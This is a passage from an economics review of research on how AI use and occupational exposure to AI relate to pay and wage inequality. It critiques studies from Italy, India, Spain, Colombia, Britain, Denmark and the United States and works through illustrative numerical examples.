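Firm surveys measure the share of firms that use AI rather than the share of workers. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 13.5% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2024 and 20% in 2025. Henseke found a similar rate, 13.8%, among employees of comparable organisations in 2024. But a firm counts as a user whether one employee uses AI or all of them do, and managers may not know about staff who use their own accounts. Firm surveys also can't show whether the users are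 the firm's best-paid or worst-paid employees.

The share of American workers using generative AI at work rose from 26% in late 2024 to 43% in early 2026, according to surveys by Alexander Bick and co-authors that Henseke cites.

### Who uses AI

AI use rises steeply with income and education. *Who Benefits From AI?* (Bailey, 2026) reports the following figures from the US Census Bureau and an April 2026 poll by the *Financial Times* and Focaldata.

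| Survey | Measure of use | Higher group | Lower group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, by household income | American adults who used AI in the past two months | 77% ($150,000 or more) | 42% (under $25,000) |
| Census Bureau, by education | American adults who used AI in the past two months | 75% (bachelor's degree) | 33% (no high-school diploma) |
| *Financial Times* and Focaldata | American and British workers who use AI daily | Over 60% (high earners) | 16% (lower earners) |

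The Census figures include use at home and classify people by household income, so the poll is more relevant to wages. The poll also shows a wider gap, perhaps because it counts only daily use.

Part of the gap comes from the kind of work people do. In the European survey, 1.5% of the least exposed fifth of the workforce used AI, compared with nearly 25% of the most exposed fifth. Use was 10.1 percentage points higher for each standard deviation of occupational exposure. This difference fell to 4.9 points when Henseke compared workers with similar education, computer use, employers and industries. The difference per standard deviation was 3.8 points larger for graduates than for other employees.

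These gaps in use don't show who gains most from AI. Suppose AI raised daily users' pay by 5% among high earners and 20% among low earners. With 60% of high earners and 16% of low earners using it daily, average pay would rise by 3.0% among high earners and 3.2% among low earners. There is some reason to think gains differ in this way. In an Anthropic survey of 81,000 Claude users, the largest self-reported productivity gains were at both ends of the wage distribution. But among Americans who had used AI, 53% of those with incomes above $150,000 told the Census Bureau it made them more productive, compared with 30% of those with incomes below $25,000.

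### Why exposure doesn't predict who gains

Most indices also show exposure rising with pay, though not all the way to the top. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), which uses Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, finds that exposure generally rises up to the 80th–90th percentiles of earnings. Generative AI could do around half the work in occupations at that level, which include programmers and engineers. Exposure then falls sharply in the highest-paid occupations, such as executives and medical specialists.

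The pattern is consistent with AI either widening or narrowing wage inequality. An example is the economy with a low-skilled, a middle-skilled and a high-skilled worker, with an elasticity of substitution of 2 between their tasks. AI affects only the complex task, so only the best-paid worker is exposed. In one case AI doubles that worker's speed, and in the other a machine does the same work for $40 an hour.

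| | Low-skilled | Middle | High-skilled | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $20.0 | $30.0 | $50.0 | 2.5 |
| AI doubles the high-skilled worker's speed | $24.1 | $36.2 | $85.4 | 3.5 |
| A machine does complex work for $40 an hour | $26.7 | $40.0 | $40.0 | 1.5 |

In Rockall and colleagues' model of Britain, where exposure rises with income, AI narrowed wage inequality, but the narrowing nearly disappeared when AI made some exposed workers more productive. An exposure index would give the same scores in both cases. To estimate wage effects from exposure, researchers need evidence on whether AI replaces exposed workers, helps them or makes their work easier for others to do, and on how demand for their work responds.

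### Separating the tool from the person

Measures of use avoid the problem of unrealised potential, but comparing the pay of users and non-users has the same pencil problem. If the *Financial Times* poll had equal numbers of high and low earners, about 79% of daily users would be high earners, compared with 32% of everyone else, whether or not AI had changed anyone's pay.

Comparing people in the same occupation only partly separates the effect of AI use on pay from other influences. Henseke found that among workers with equal occupational exposure, AI use was more common among men, graduates, people with more analytical work and people with more say in how their organisation was run. Several of these characteristics could affect pay without AI. Researchers can't adjust for an employee's influence at work if the survey didn't measure it.

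In the European survey, AI users were 13 percentage points more likely than non-users to report that technology had removed some of their tasks, even after Henseke adjusted for occupation, industry, country and other characteristics. This evidence concerns tasks, not wages, but it illustrates why comparing users with non-users can be misleading, since people may be more likely to use AI in jobs that are already changing.

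To test this, Henseke grouped workers who use computers by country and broad occupation. Where AI use was 10 points higher, the share reporting lost tasks was 1.9 points higher. When Henseke compared groups in the same broad occupation across countries, the difference fell to 0.3 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study had only 344 groups and its interviews took place early in AI's spread, so a small effect could have gone undetected. Still, most of the original difference between groups came from the kinds of jobs in which people use AI.

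## Estimates across the wage distribution in single countries

Estimates of how AI relates to pay at different wage or skill levels differ between countries. In Italy, the pay advantage of jobs exposed to AI is largest at the top of the wage distribution, while among Indian graduates it is largest near the middle. Spanish and Colombian researchers conclude that AI widens inequality, while British researchers find the largest gains among low-skilled workers who use AI a lot. Only the British researchers asked workers whether they used AI. The others looked at what kind of job people had, and jobs that involve analysis or management paid well long before AI arrived.

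### Exposed jobs in Italy

*AI occupational exposure and wage distribution* (Brunetti and Mussida, 2025) uses Italian social security records for 2011 to 2019, linked to the reports employers must file when a job starts, changes or ends. The sample has about 12.7 million observations, and the regressions use 12.0 million of them. Each observation is one person's longest job in one year, so the same worker can appear up to nine times. The outcome is the log of weekly pay before tax, adjusted for part-time hours.

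Brunetti and Mussida built their own exposure index from a 2013 survey that asked 16,000 Italian workers about the content of their jobs. They chose 26 questions they considered relevant to AI, on subjects such as mathematics, programming, problem solving and teamwork, and averaged the answers for each occupation. Physicists score 100, police chiefs 93, shop assistants 6 and street vendors of services 0. They intend the index to capture mainly jobs that AI would help people do. In the regressions, an occupation counts as exposed if its score is above the median.

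The unconditional quantile regressions give coefficients of 0.034 at the 10th percentile, 0.017 at the median and 0.051 at the 90th. Brunetti and Mussida describe these as wage premiums of 3.4%, 1.7% and 5.1% and conclude that AI could worsen inequality and polarise the labour market.

However, the paper defines each coefficient as the change in a percentile when 10% of employees switch from one type of job to the other, not as the extra pay of an exposed worker. A coefficient of 0.051 therefore means that the 90th percentile would rise by about 5.1 log points if a tenth of all employees moved from less exposed to more exposed jobs. An ordinary unconditional coefficient would be ten times as large. The figures for education support this reading. At the 90th percentile, a university degree has a coefficient of 0.044 compared with the lowest level of schooling. It would be surprising if a degree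 raised pay by only 4.4%, but 44 log points is quite normal.

The three published figures also apply only to agriculture, which makes up 0.5% of the sample. The regression lets the effect of exposure differ by sector, with agriculture as the reference, so the figure for any other sector is the agricultural figure plus an adjustment. This table adds the adjustments for the five largest sectors, in log points for a 10% shift of workers.

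| Sector | Share of sample | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 0.5% | 3.4 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Manufacturing | 22.0% | 0.9 | 1.1 | 7.4 |
| Property and business services | 15.8% | 2.5 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Wholesale and retail | 14.8% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 4.7 |
| Public administration and other services | 14.6% | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Hotels and restaurants | 12.1% | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
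| All twelve sectors, weighted by share | 100% | 1.4 | 1.2 | 4.3 |

In the weighted average, the dip at the median almost disappears, but the larger effect at the top remains. Exposed jobs are therefore associated with a wider wage gap in the upper half of the distribution, with little sign of polarisation. In public administration and other services, the effect is smallest at the top. Brunetti and Mussida report a premium of 18% at the median in property and business services, but this is a misplaced decimal point, since the coefficients add up to 0.018, or about 1.8%.

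The larger problem is that the index may have little to do with AI. When Brunetti and Mussida used only the questions about work styles, such as cooperation, teamwork, innovation and analytical thinking, the coefficients (2.4, 1.1 and 4.3 log points) followed the same pattern as those of the full index. Any measure that ranks scientists and managers above shop assistants would probably produce a similar pattern.

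Before adjustment, workers in jobs exposed to AI earn 18.5 log points more than other workers at the 10th percentile, 20.1 more at the median and 50.5 more at the 90th. Differences in education, age, sector and other recorded characteristics account for 17% of the gap at the 10th percentile and 44% at the 90th. Brunetti and Mussida suggest that AI may have made workers' skills easier to observe, which would shrink the unexplained share. However, their data do not show whether anyone used AI, and they note that the decomposition does not identify causes. They also pool all nine years from 2011 to 2019, so their estimates do not show whether the advantage of exposed jobs grew as AI spread.

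### A hump among Indian graduates

Mishra (2026), in *The Privilege of Exposure*, used the 2025 round of India's official labour force survey, which includes 82,830 employed graduates. The earnings analysis covers the 45,757 with regular salaried jobs, not the self-employed or casual labourers. Mishra measured exposure to AI mainly with the index that Felten, Raj and Seamans built from the abilities each job requires.

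Among graduates of the same age and sex in the same district, those whose AI exposure is one standard deviation higher earn 20 log points more. Unconditional quantile regressions show how this advantage varies across the pay distribution of salaried graduates.

| Percentile | 10th | 25th | 50th | 75th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log points per standard deviation of exposure | 13.5 | 22.4 | 28.3 | 18.8 | 13.6 |

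The effect peaks at about 32 log points near the 40th percentile. If every salaried graduate's job moved up the index by a tenth of a standard deviation, the 10th and 90th percentiles would each rise by about 1.4 log points and the median by 2.8. The 50/10 gap would widen by about 1.5 log points, the 90/50 gap would narrow by the same amount, and the 90/10 gap would stay the same. This pattern is the reverse of the U-shape that routine-biased change predicts.

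Mishra explains the pattern by where exposed jobs fall in the wage distribution. Clerical and junior professional work is exposed and pays middling graduate salaries, while graduates without such jobs often earn less. At the top, some high earners work in exposed occupations such as software and finance, and others in less exposed ones such as medicine. Exposure therefore distinguishes high earners from each other less clearly than it distinguishes middle earners from low earners. This is a plausible account of pay differences between occupations, and it could hold even if AI hasn't changed anyone's pay. Mishra says that exposure is not adoption, and that adoption in India is still limited outside IT and finance.

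The result also depends on the index. A task-based index gives an average premium of 18.4 log points, close to the first, but the International Labour Organization's index of generative AI gives 4.7, statistically indistinguishable from zero. When Mishra allowed the relationship to curve, pay rose with the International Labour Organization's score up to about one standard deviation above the average occupation and then fell. By this estimate, the most exposed occupations, mostly clerical, pay about 17 log points less than occupations of average exposure. The regressions also don't adjust for field of study or postgraduate degrees, both of which affect who becomes a programmer.

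Mishra focuses mainly on caste. Graduates from the Scheduled Castes, the official category for groups historically treated as untouchable, are 0.24 to 0.27 standard deviations less exposed to AI than mostly upper-caste graduates in the same district. Part of the reason is that 24.6% of them work in farm or elementary jobs, such as construction labouring, compared with 12.1% of the mostly upper-caste group. Mishra expects AI to widen the caste pay gap because its gains will go to people in exposed jobs. That follows only if AI mostly makes those people more productive and doesn't replace them or simplify their work.

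### Changes in Spanish pay

Studying changes in pay can work better than comparing jobs at one time, because a job's long-standing pay advantage doesn't show up as a change. Sebastian, Salas-Rojo and colleagues (2026), in *New technologies and the rise of wage inequality*, divided Spanish full-time employees into 408 groups by sex, age band, education and region. They regressed the growth of each group's average pay on its initial exposure to technology, its initial pay and conditions such as trade, employment and firms' market power.

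Their main finding is that groups more exposed to automation between 2000 and 2019 had slower pay growth. They measured exposure on a scale from 0 to 1, by how routine a group's jobs were compared with how much abstract work they involved. Because technology and pay can affect each other, they also used an instrument that predicts each group's exposure from the industries where its members had worked ten years earlier and from how routine other groups' jobs in those industries were. With this instrument and all the control variables, the coefficient on exposure is −1.01.

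To estimate how automation affected inequality, they removed its effect from each group's pay and recalculated the Gini coefficient. Suppose one group has an exposure of 0.8 and another 0.2. With a coefficient of −1, the method adds 80 log points to the first group's pay and 20 to the second's, so the first gains 60 log points relative to the second. Adjusting all 408 groups this way lowered the 2019 Gini coefficient by 21.5%. This figure is an estimate for routine automation over two decades and does not measure the effect of AI.

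The researchers studied AI only between 2015 and 2019, measuring exposure with an earlier version of the Felten index and with Webb's patent index. In ordinary regressions, pay grew faster in groups that were more exposed to AI on either index. These groups were already well paid, so the gap between them and other workers widened. Automation had widened inequality by holding back pay mainly in the middle. Without the estimated effect of AI, the Gini coefficient in 2019 would have been 9.9% lower with the Felten index. With Webb's index it would have been 13.6% higher, which implies that AI reduced inequality, but the regression coefficient behind that figure is not statistically significant.

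The AI estimates are also too large to be credible. The Felten coefficient is 0.887 with the instrument and all controls. Taken literally, this means that over four years AI raised pay by 89 log points more in the most exposed group than in the least exposed, more than doubling the ratio of their pay. The effect would also account for a third of the pay gap between highly educated and less educated workers in 2019. Yet Sebastian and colleagues chose 2015 as the starting point because AI's effects were hard to detect before then even in the United States, and they describe Spain as a follower in adopting new technology.

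Weak instruments may be part of the reason. The first-stage F-statistic, which measures how well the instrument predicts exposure, is 8.1 for the Felten index and 1.4 for Webb's, while economists usually want at least 10. When the researchers instrumented for both automation and the Felten index in the same regression, the two coefficients became about −7 and −8, with even larger standard errors. Random error in the group averages is probably another reason. Groups with low initial pay closed about half the gap with other groups in only four years, as would happen if some had looked poorly paid only because of error in one year's survey. The researchers conclude that the period is too short to accurately estimate the size of AI's causal effect.

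Their inequality measure has problems too. It is the Gini coefficient of the logs of pay, which across the 408 group averages was 0.026 in 2019, compared with 0.232 for pay in euros. The 21.5% fall is from 0.026 to about 0.020. The Gini coefficient of logs also changes when everyone's pay rises by the same percentage. If each of the ten wages from $10 to $62 rises by 20%, the ordinary Gini coefficient stays at 0.309, but the one calculated from logs falls from 0.100 to 0.095. Removing automation raises pay in every exposed group, so some of the 21.5% fall may come from this effect. With AI, the effect works in the opposite direction and hides part of the fall. In both cases, the measure leaves out inequality within the groups.

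One of the researchers, Sebastian (2026), has since ranked occupations by average pay and tracked their employment up to 2024 in *Cambio tecnológico, estructura ocupacional y desigualdad de género en España*. Between 1994 and 2014, employment shrank in the middle of the ranking and grew at both ends. Between 2014 and 2024, it shrank at the bottom and grew at the top, which Sebastian considers consistent with AI helping skilled workers. A workforce with more graduates might also produce this pattern, which concerns employment rather than pay.

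### Colombia and an adoption score without AI

*Augmented Human Capital* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reports the steepest rise across the wage distribution of any of these studies. It uses data on 105,517 workers from Colombia's 2024 household survey, with about 71,000 of them in the main regressions. To measure how much AI could help people in each occupation, Espinal Maya used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to score 18,796 task descriptions from the US Labor Department's database from 0 to 100. The occupation scores have a correlation of 0.86 with the Felten index.

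Under the theory, a job with a high score should pay more where employers have adopted AI. Espinal Maya tested this by estimating how the pay advantage of high-scoring jobs changes with a measure of adoption. At the 10th percentile, one standard deviation more adoption adds 1.4 log points to the advantage of a job that scores one standard deviation higher. At the 90th percentile, it adds 26.9 log points. Espinal Maya concludes that AI increases inequality and likens the result to the classical skill premium, except that the return is to the type of thinking a job involves and not to education itself.

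The survey has no question about AI, so the adoption measure is a proxy. For each of 677 pairings of sector and occupation group, it combines the share of workers in formal jobs, meaning registered ones with legal protections (weighted 30%), average education (25%), the share of workers in large firms (25%), and average income (20%).

Even if nobody in Colombia used AI, large law firms would get a high adoption score because their staff are formally employed, educated and well paid, and small family workshops would get a low one. Analytical work would probably also pay better in the law firms, since large formal employers tend to pay professionals more. The regression would then show a wage premium for using AI. Including average income in the score makes the problem worse, because pay is then used to explain pay. The estimate may resemble the skill premium simply because it measures the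 same thing with different variables.

When Espinal Maya shuffles the occupation scores at random, the effect disappears, so it depends on the content of jobs, though not necessarily on AI. An instrument based on each sector's capital intensity in 2018 and 2019 gives a larger effect, 0.234, but capital-intensive sectors may pay analytical workers more for reasons unrelated to AI.

The paper's numbers also conflict. The effect of adoption for all workers is 0.147 in the text and 0.014 in the table, and for formal workers it is 0.164 in the text and 0.051 in the table. The test meant to prove that formal jobs make the difference gives 0.272 in the results section and 0.519 in the abstract. When the regression compares workers within the same sector, the effect in the table is −0.014. The quantile results seem to fit the larger figures, since effects that rise from 0.014 at the bottom to 0.269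 at the top would hardly average 0.014. Until someone reconciles these numbers, the Colombian estimates can't support a conclusion in either direction.

The paper describes its method only as quantile regression, which usually means the conditional kind. If so, the country's 90/10 ratio could still move in the opposite direction.

### AI users in the United Kingdom

Schulz, Valizade and Stuart (2025), in *Artificial intelligence technologies and employee pay in the United Kingdom*, surveyed 6,000 people online in May and June 2023, including 5,460 employees. Respondents rated how often they used AI software and AI-powered hardware, such as automated machines and robots, from 1 (never) to 5 (always), and the researchers averaged the two ratings. They also surveyed 2,001 employers by telephone between 2021 and 2023 about investment in AI.

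The researchers could not link workers to their own employers, although the paper calls the data matched. They sorted both surveys into 576 combinations of industry, region and firm size, and assigned each worker the average answer of the employers in the same combination.

They then used a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree predicts pay by repeatedly splitting workers by characteristics such as occupation, age or hours. Unlike a simple regression, a random forest can find effects that appear only at certain levels of AI use. The model explained 38 to 40% of the variation in pay. Occupational skill level was the most important of the 13 predictors, and employees' use of AI was the fourth.

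Predicted pay rose with AI use in every group. It rose slightly and steadily for people with degrees. For people without qualifications, it hardly changed until they used AI most or all of the time, and then it rose more than in any other group. The results by occupational skill level were similar, with the largest gains in elementary jobs. This pattern is the opposite of the Colombian one, and it is what one would expect if AI simplified work or helped weaker workers most.

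The effect on the overall wage distribution is less clear. Higher-skilled workers used AI significantly more, and Schulz and colleagues warn that this could widen pay gaps even if each low-skilled user gains more. They did not estimate effects at wage percentiles, so their results can't be converted into a 90/10 ratio.

The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the survey recorded pay in only six bands. The average prediction moves from the second band towards the third as use increases. Schulz and colleagues say that moving from the middle of the second band to the middle of the third is a 14.7% raise, but that is the increase from the middle of the second to the bottom of the third. Moving between the middles, from about £12.20 to £16 an hour, is a 31% raise.

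The study also doesn't show that AI caused the higher pay. It surveyed people only once, and Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that better-paying firms may be more likely to invest in AI. At least half the respondents had a degree or equivalent, so the group without qualifications who used AI constantly was probably small and may have had unusual jobs. A warehouse worker who runs robots all day could earn more than other warehouse workers because the job carries more responsibility. As with the higher pay of workers who use pencils, the difference may come from the job rather than the tool, although this survey did ask about AI use.

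Schulz and colleagues also found that where employers consulted or negotiated with staff over pay, predicted pay was more equal among AI users, mainly because the least qualified earned more. Only about a third of employers did this. This suggests that the gains from AI may depend on bargaining as well as on technology, but the finding relies on the average practice of similar employers, and the survey could not distinguish consultation from negotiation.

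### AI use and job type

Only the British results measure AI use, and they can't separate it from the kinds of people and jobs that use it. The Italian and Indian results measure how much more certain types of job pay. The Colombian result combines job type with type of employer. The Spanish AI estimates use job type to explain changes in pay, which is closer to an effect of technology, but they cover a period when there was little AI. The estimates use different units, so their sizes aren't comparable.

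| Study | Workers and years | What the technology variable records | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brunetti and Mussida, Italy | Employees, 2011–2019 | Job content in a 2013 survey | 1.4, 1.2 and 4.3 log points at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles if 10% of workers shift to exposed jobs (average across sectors) | Job type |
| Mishra, India | Salaried graduates, 2025 | Abilities a job requires, matched to AI applications | 13.5, 28.3 and 13.6 log points at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles per standard deviation of exposure | Job type |
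| Sebastian and colleagues, Spain | 408 groups of employees, 2000–2019 | How routine a group's jobs are | Gini coefficient of log pay 21.5% lower without automation | Routine automation |
| Sebastian and colleagues, Spain | The same groups, 2015–2019 | Job abilities or AI patents | Gini coefficient of log pay 9.9% lower or 13.6% higher without AI, depending on the index | Changes in pay by job type |
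| Espinal Maya, Colombia | Workers, 2024 | Task scores, combined with formality, education, income and firm size | Extra premium of 0.014 at the 10th percentile and 0.269 at the 90th | Job type and employer type |
| Schulz and colleagues, United Kingdom | Employees, 2023 | How often workers say they use AI | Largest gains for the least qualified, if they use AI most or all of the time | AI use, but not its causal effect |

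## Pay in exposed jobs since 2022

Exposed jobs already paid well before AI, so researchers who study recent years look at changes in pay. Most ask whether pay in exposed jobs has grown faster or slower than pay in other jobs since ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Their estimates range from a fall of about 10% in starting pay to a rise of about 1% in hourly pay. The researchers with the best records of who uses AI found no effect.

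### Comparing before and after

Suppose average pay in exposed jobs rises from $40 an hour in 2022 to $42 in 2025, while average pay in less exposed jobs rises from $20 to $21.60. Pay has risen by 4.9 log points in exposed jobs and 7.7 in the others. The difference between these changes, −2.8 log points, is a difference-in-differences estimate.

With many jobs and many years, researchers make the same comparison with a regression:

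ln(wage of job j in year t) = job constant + year constant + β · exposure of job j · after

"After" is 1 from 2023 onwards and 0 before. The job constants account for lasting differences between jobs, and the year constants account for anything that affects pay in all jobs together, such as inflation. β is the extra change in log pay for a job with an exposure score of 1, compared with a job that scores 0.

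β is the effect of AI only if pay in both kinds of job would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can estimate a separate β for each year and check that the values before 2022 are close to zero. If exposed jobs were already gaining or losing ground, the later estimates may just continue the trend.

Pay in low-wage jobs surged after the pandemic, and many of these jobs, such as cooking and cleaning, have little exposure to AI. Pay in exposed jobs would therefore have lagged behind even without ChatGPT, which makes it hard to believe that pay in exposed and unexposed jobs would otherwise have grown equally. A regression that compares long averages can also put the change in the wrong years. Suppose cooks' pay rises by 5 log points relative to office clerks' pay in 2021 and by another 5 in 2022, and the gap then stays the same. Comparing the average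 for 2015–2022 with the average for 2023–2025 gives the clerks a loss of 8 log points after ChatGPT, although their relative pay did not change in those years.

Interest rates are another problem because they began to rise in March 2022 and may have hit software firms and banks harder than restaurants. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) found that job advertisements fell more in exposed occupations, but that the fall began before ChatGPT's release and fits the rise in interest rates better. The finding appears in the Brookings review *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*.

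Even a clean comparison measures only relative pay. If AI lowered pay by 3% in every job, exposed or not, β would be zero.

### Danish chatbot users

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) measures AI use directly, with a late-2024 survey of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, office clerks, software developers and teachers. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to each person's monthly pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024. The paper compares chatbot users with non-users of similar age and experience in the same occupation.

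Workers who used chatbots earned about 9% more than non-users if their employers encouraged it, and 4% more if not. This resembles the premium that Krueger found for computers, but Danish records show that the whole gap existed before ChatGPT was released. After the release, users' pay grew no faster than non-users' pay. The monthly estimates rule out an effect larger than 3% in either direction, and the annual estimates rule out one larger than 2%. If pay at the American 90th percentile rose by 2% and pay at the 10th didn't change, the 90/10 ratio would rise only from 4.6 to 4.7.

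The estimate was also close to zero for daily users, for people who said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day, and for people whose employers provided both chatbots and training. No occupation showed a significant effect, though the estimates for single occupations are less precise. When Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers directly, 97.7% of users said that chatbots hadn't affected their earnings.

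Users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation since ChatGPT's release, especially into IT support and office work, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish employees. About 3 of those points came from moving into occupations that generally pay better. AI may have helped these workers do jobs they couldn't have done before, but people often change occupation because the new one pays more, so most of the 12 points could have nothing to do with AI. There were too few of these workers to noticeably change average earnings.

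Comparing users with non-users would miss an effect on everyone's pay in an occupation, but Humlum and Vestergaard found little sign of one. The 11 occupations' share of Danish earnings and hours stayed at about 20%, and 99.5% of non-users reported no effect on their own pay.

### Lower pay in American knowledge work

Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, reached a very different result for American industries such as finance, information and professional services. They scored occupations' exposure with Eloundou and colleagues' index. Their pay data for all workers came from a government survey of employers, and their data for new jobs came from Revelio, a company that compiles online CVs and job advertisements. The table compares jobs at the 90th percentile of exposure with jobs at the 10th.

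| Measure of pay, after inflation | Latest year | Change relative to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Median hourly pay, all workers | 2025 | −4.9% |
| Advertised pay | 2026 | −8.7% |
| Starting pay, all new jobs | 2026 | −10.8% |
| Starting pay, junior jobs | 2026 | −7.5% |
| Starting pay, mid-level jobs | 2026 | −3.2% |
| Starting pay, senior jobs | 2026 | −1.8% (not significant) |

Starting pay fell more across all new jobs than at any of the three levels of seniority, so the overall fall can't be an average of the three. Part of it probably comes from a shift towards lower-level posts in exposed jobs, which would reduce average starting pay even if no post paid less. Differences between the samples may explain the rest. The figures by seniority therefore better show how pay changed for a given kind of job.

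Azar and colleagues address several common alternative explanations. They compare jobs within the same industry and year, or within the same firm for new jobs, so a firm that held back all pay because of high interest rates would not produce the result. They also adjust for how many job advertisements in each occupation offered remote work. Before 2022, pay in more and less exposed jobs moved together.

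The size of the effect is less certain. In the employer survey, the average fall after 2022 is 4.6%, but this figure depends on weights that make more and less exposed jobs resemble each other. Another way of calculating the weights gives about 6.8%, and leaving them out gives 1.3%. Revelio also estimates many starting wages from the employer, job title and location, although advertised pay, which it observes directly, fell too.

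Employment in exposed jobs didn't fall noticeably, so Azar and colleagues looked for another reason why pay might have fallen. They found that the yearly share of workers in the most exposed jobs who moved to another employer fell by 2.8 percentage points, or 29% of its earlier level. The share who left and found no new job soon afterwards hardly changed. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, used different American data and also found that job switching fell more among exposed workers. Workers with fewer outside offers have less power to ask for a raise.

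Workers may also have become less likely to leave over low pay. In the most exposed fifth of jobs, a 1% higher wage reduced the number of people leaving by about 5.2% before ChatGPT and by about 2.9% afterwards. Azar and colleagues conclude that employers have gained power over pay, but they can't tell whether AI reduced demand for the work, made employers choosier or made it harder for workers to move elsewhere.

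A fall in junior pay could narrow the gap between junior staff and lower-paid workers while widening the gap between junior and senior staff. Suppose a firm starts cleaners on $16 an hour, junior analysts on $25 and senior analysts on $70. If junior pay falls by 7.5% and the other wages stay the same, junior analysts earn 1.45 times as much as cleaners instead of 1.56, but senior analysts earn 3.03 times as much as juniors instead of 2.8. The effect on the country's 90/10 ratio depends on how many workers are in each kind of job. Among juniors, the largest estimated fall in pay was for those over 40, so "junior" doesn't always mean young.

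An earlier version of the paper, *AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2025), compared firms instead of jobs. It ranked firms by their staff's exposure in October 2022 and used the least exposed fifth as the comparison group. Average starting pay at the other firms fell by 4.5% relative to that group. It fell by 6.3% for juniors and 5.9% for mid-level staff, while senior pay stayed the same or rose.

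Pay fell most for junior staff in both the 2025 and 2026 versions, but the two aren't independent evidence. The 2025 version compares firms, which leaves more room for the pandemic and interest rates to affect the result, since firms with few exposed jobs are different kinds of business. The 2026 version compares jobs within the same firm and shows a much smaller fall for mid-level staff. The 2025 version also shows that exposed firms began to hire less-educated people for junior and mid-level posts, so some of the fall in pay may reflect a change in who was hired.

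### Higher pay in exposed industries

Makridis and Johnston found that pay had risen. In a 2026 article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, they describe their study of administrative records covering over 95% of American employers from 2017 to 2024. They compared the same industry in different states. The oil industry in Texas, for example, employs a different mix of programmers and other staff than the oil industry in Oklahoma, so its exposure to AI differs.

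Where AI exposure was one standard deviation higher, output was about 10% higher by 2024, employment 3.9% higher and the total wage bill 4.8% higher. This implies about 0.9% more pay per worker. Census survey data show a similar rise in hourly wages, of 1.0 to 1.1%. The rise was 1.4% for graduates and 0.46% for others, which would slightly widen the graduate premium. Workers received about 29 cents of each extra dollar of output, and most of the rest went to profits.

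The timing is a weakness, because output and employment began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT. Makridis and Johnston attribute this to earlier AI products for businesses, such as GitHub Copilot, which writes computer code. But the pandemic had also moved much business online, which probably helped places that already had many programmers and analysts. Ahn and Carollo's results raise a similar doubt, because the positive relationship they found between AI and wage growth weakened markedly once language models arrived. An effect of generative AI should have made it stronger.

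Even if the rise is real, it doesn't directly contradict Azar and colleagues, because an industry's average pay can rise while pay falls in each of its occupations. Suppose an industry employs ten clerks at $20 an hour and ten analysts at $40, an average of $30. If clerks' pay falls to $19 and analysts' to $39, but the industry shifts to six clerks and 14 analysts, the average rises to $33. Makridis and Johnston found much larger wage gains when they included moves between occupations, so part of the rise comes from a change in the mix of occupations. Where AI could do tasks without human help, total wages fell slightly.

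Other American evidence also shows no fall in pay. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) reports higher earnings in highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release. Economists at the Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the American central bank, wrote in 2026 that wages in AI-exposed sectors weren't falling, although employment among young workers was.

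### Low-paid occupations

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the asset manager Apollo Global Management, finds that the pay losses were at the bottom of the earnings distribution. Edlich and Slok measured an occupation's exposure by how much people use Claude for its tasks, and counted occupations scoring at least 0.5 as exposed. These occupations employ 5.8 million people, or 3.7% of the labour force.

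Across 321 occupations, real pay in those exposed to AI was about 6.7 log points lower after ChatGPT's release than if it had grown like pay in other occupations. In the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, the shortfall was 10.7 log points, which Edlich and Slok describe as 10.7% slower wage growth. In the highest-paid quarter, it was 2.8 log points and not statistically significant. Taken at face value, this is what one would expect if AI widened inequality.

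The contrast between the top and bottom quarters is weaker than it looks, because the difference of 7.9 log points has a standard error of about 4.2 and falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The quarters group occupations rather than workers, so a badly paid lawyer counts in the top quarter. The largest estimate, a fall of 24.3% in service occupations, comes from only about 22 occupations a year, and Edlich and Slok advise treating it with caution.

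The pandemic could produce the same pattern. Low-paid exposed jobs are mostly office and customer-service work, while low-paid jobs with little exposure include cooking and cleaning, where employers competed hardest for staff. The regression compares pay since 2023 with pay from 2015 to 2022. Edlich and Slok acknowledge that the aftermath of the pandemic may explain part of their result.

### Juniors whom nobody hired

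Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, found that the main change was in employment, not pay. They used records on 3.5 to 5 million workers a month from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers showed no such gap. Employers hired fewer young people but didn't dismiss more of them.

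Base pay grew at about the same rate in more and less exposed jobs. But exposed jobs have fewer young workers, who tend to earn less, and this composition effect raises average pay in those jobs.

Suppose an exposed occupation has 100 workers, whose hourly wages rise in steps of 40 cents from $20.40 to $60. The 30 lowest-paid are juniors. Another 100 people work in less exposed jobs, where hourly wages rise in steps of 20 cents from $10.20 to $30. Employers now have 19% fewer juniors in the exposed occupation, or about six people, and the missing six are those who would have earned least. Nobody else's wage changes.

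| | With the six juniors | Without them | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupation, 10th percentile | $24.00 | $26.40 | +10.0% |
| Exposed occupation, median | $40.00 | $41.20 | +3.0% |
| Exposed occupation, 90th percentile | $56.00 | $56.40 | +0.7% |
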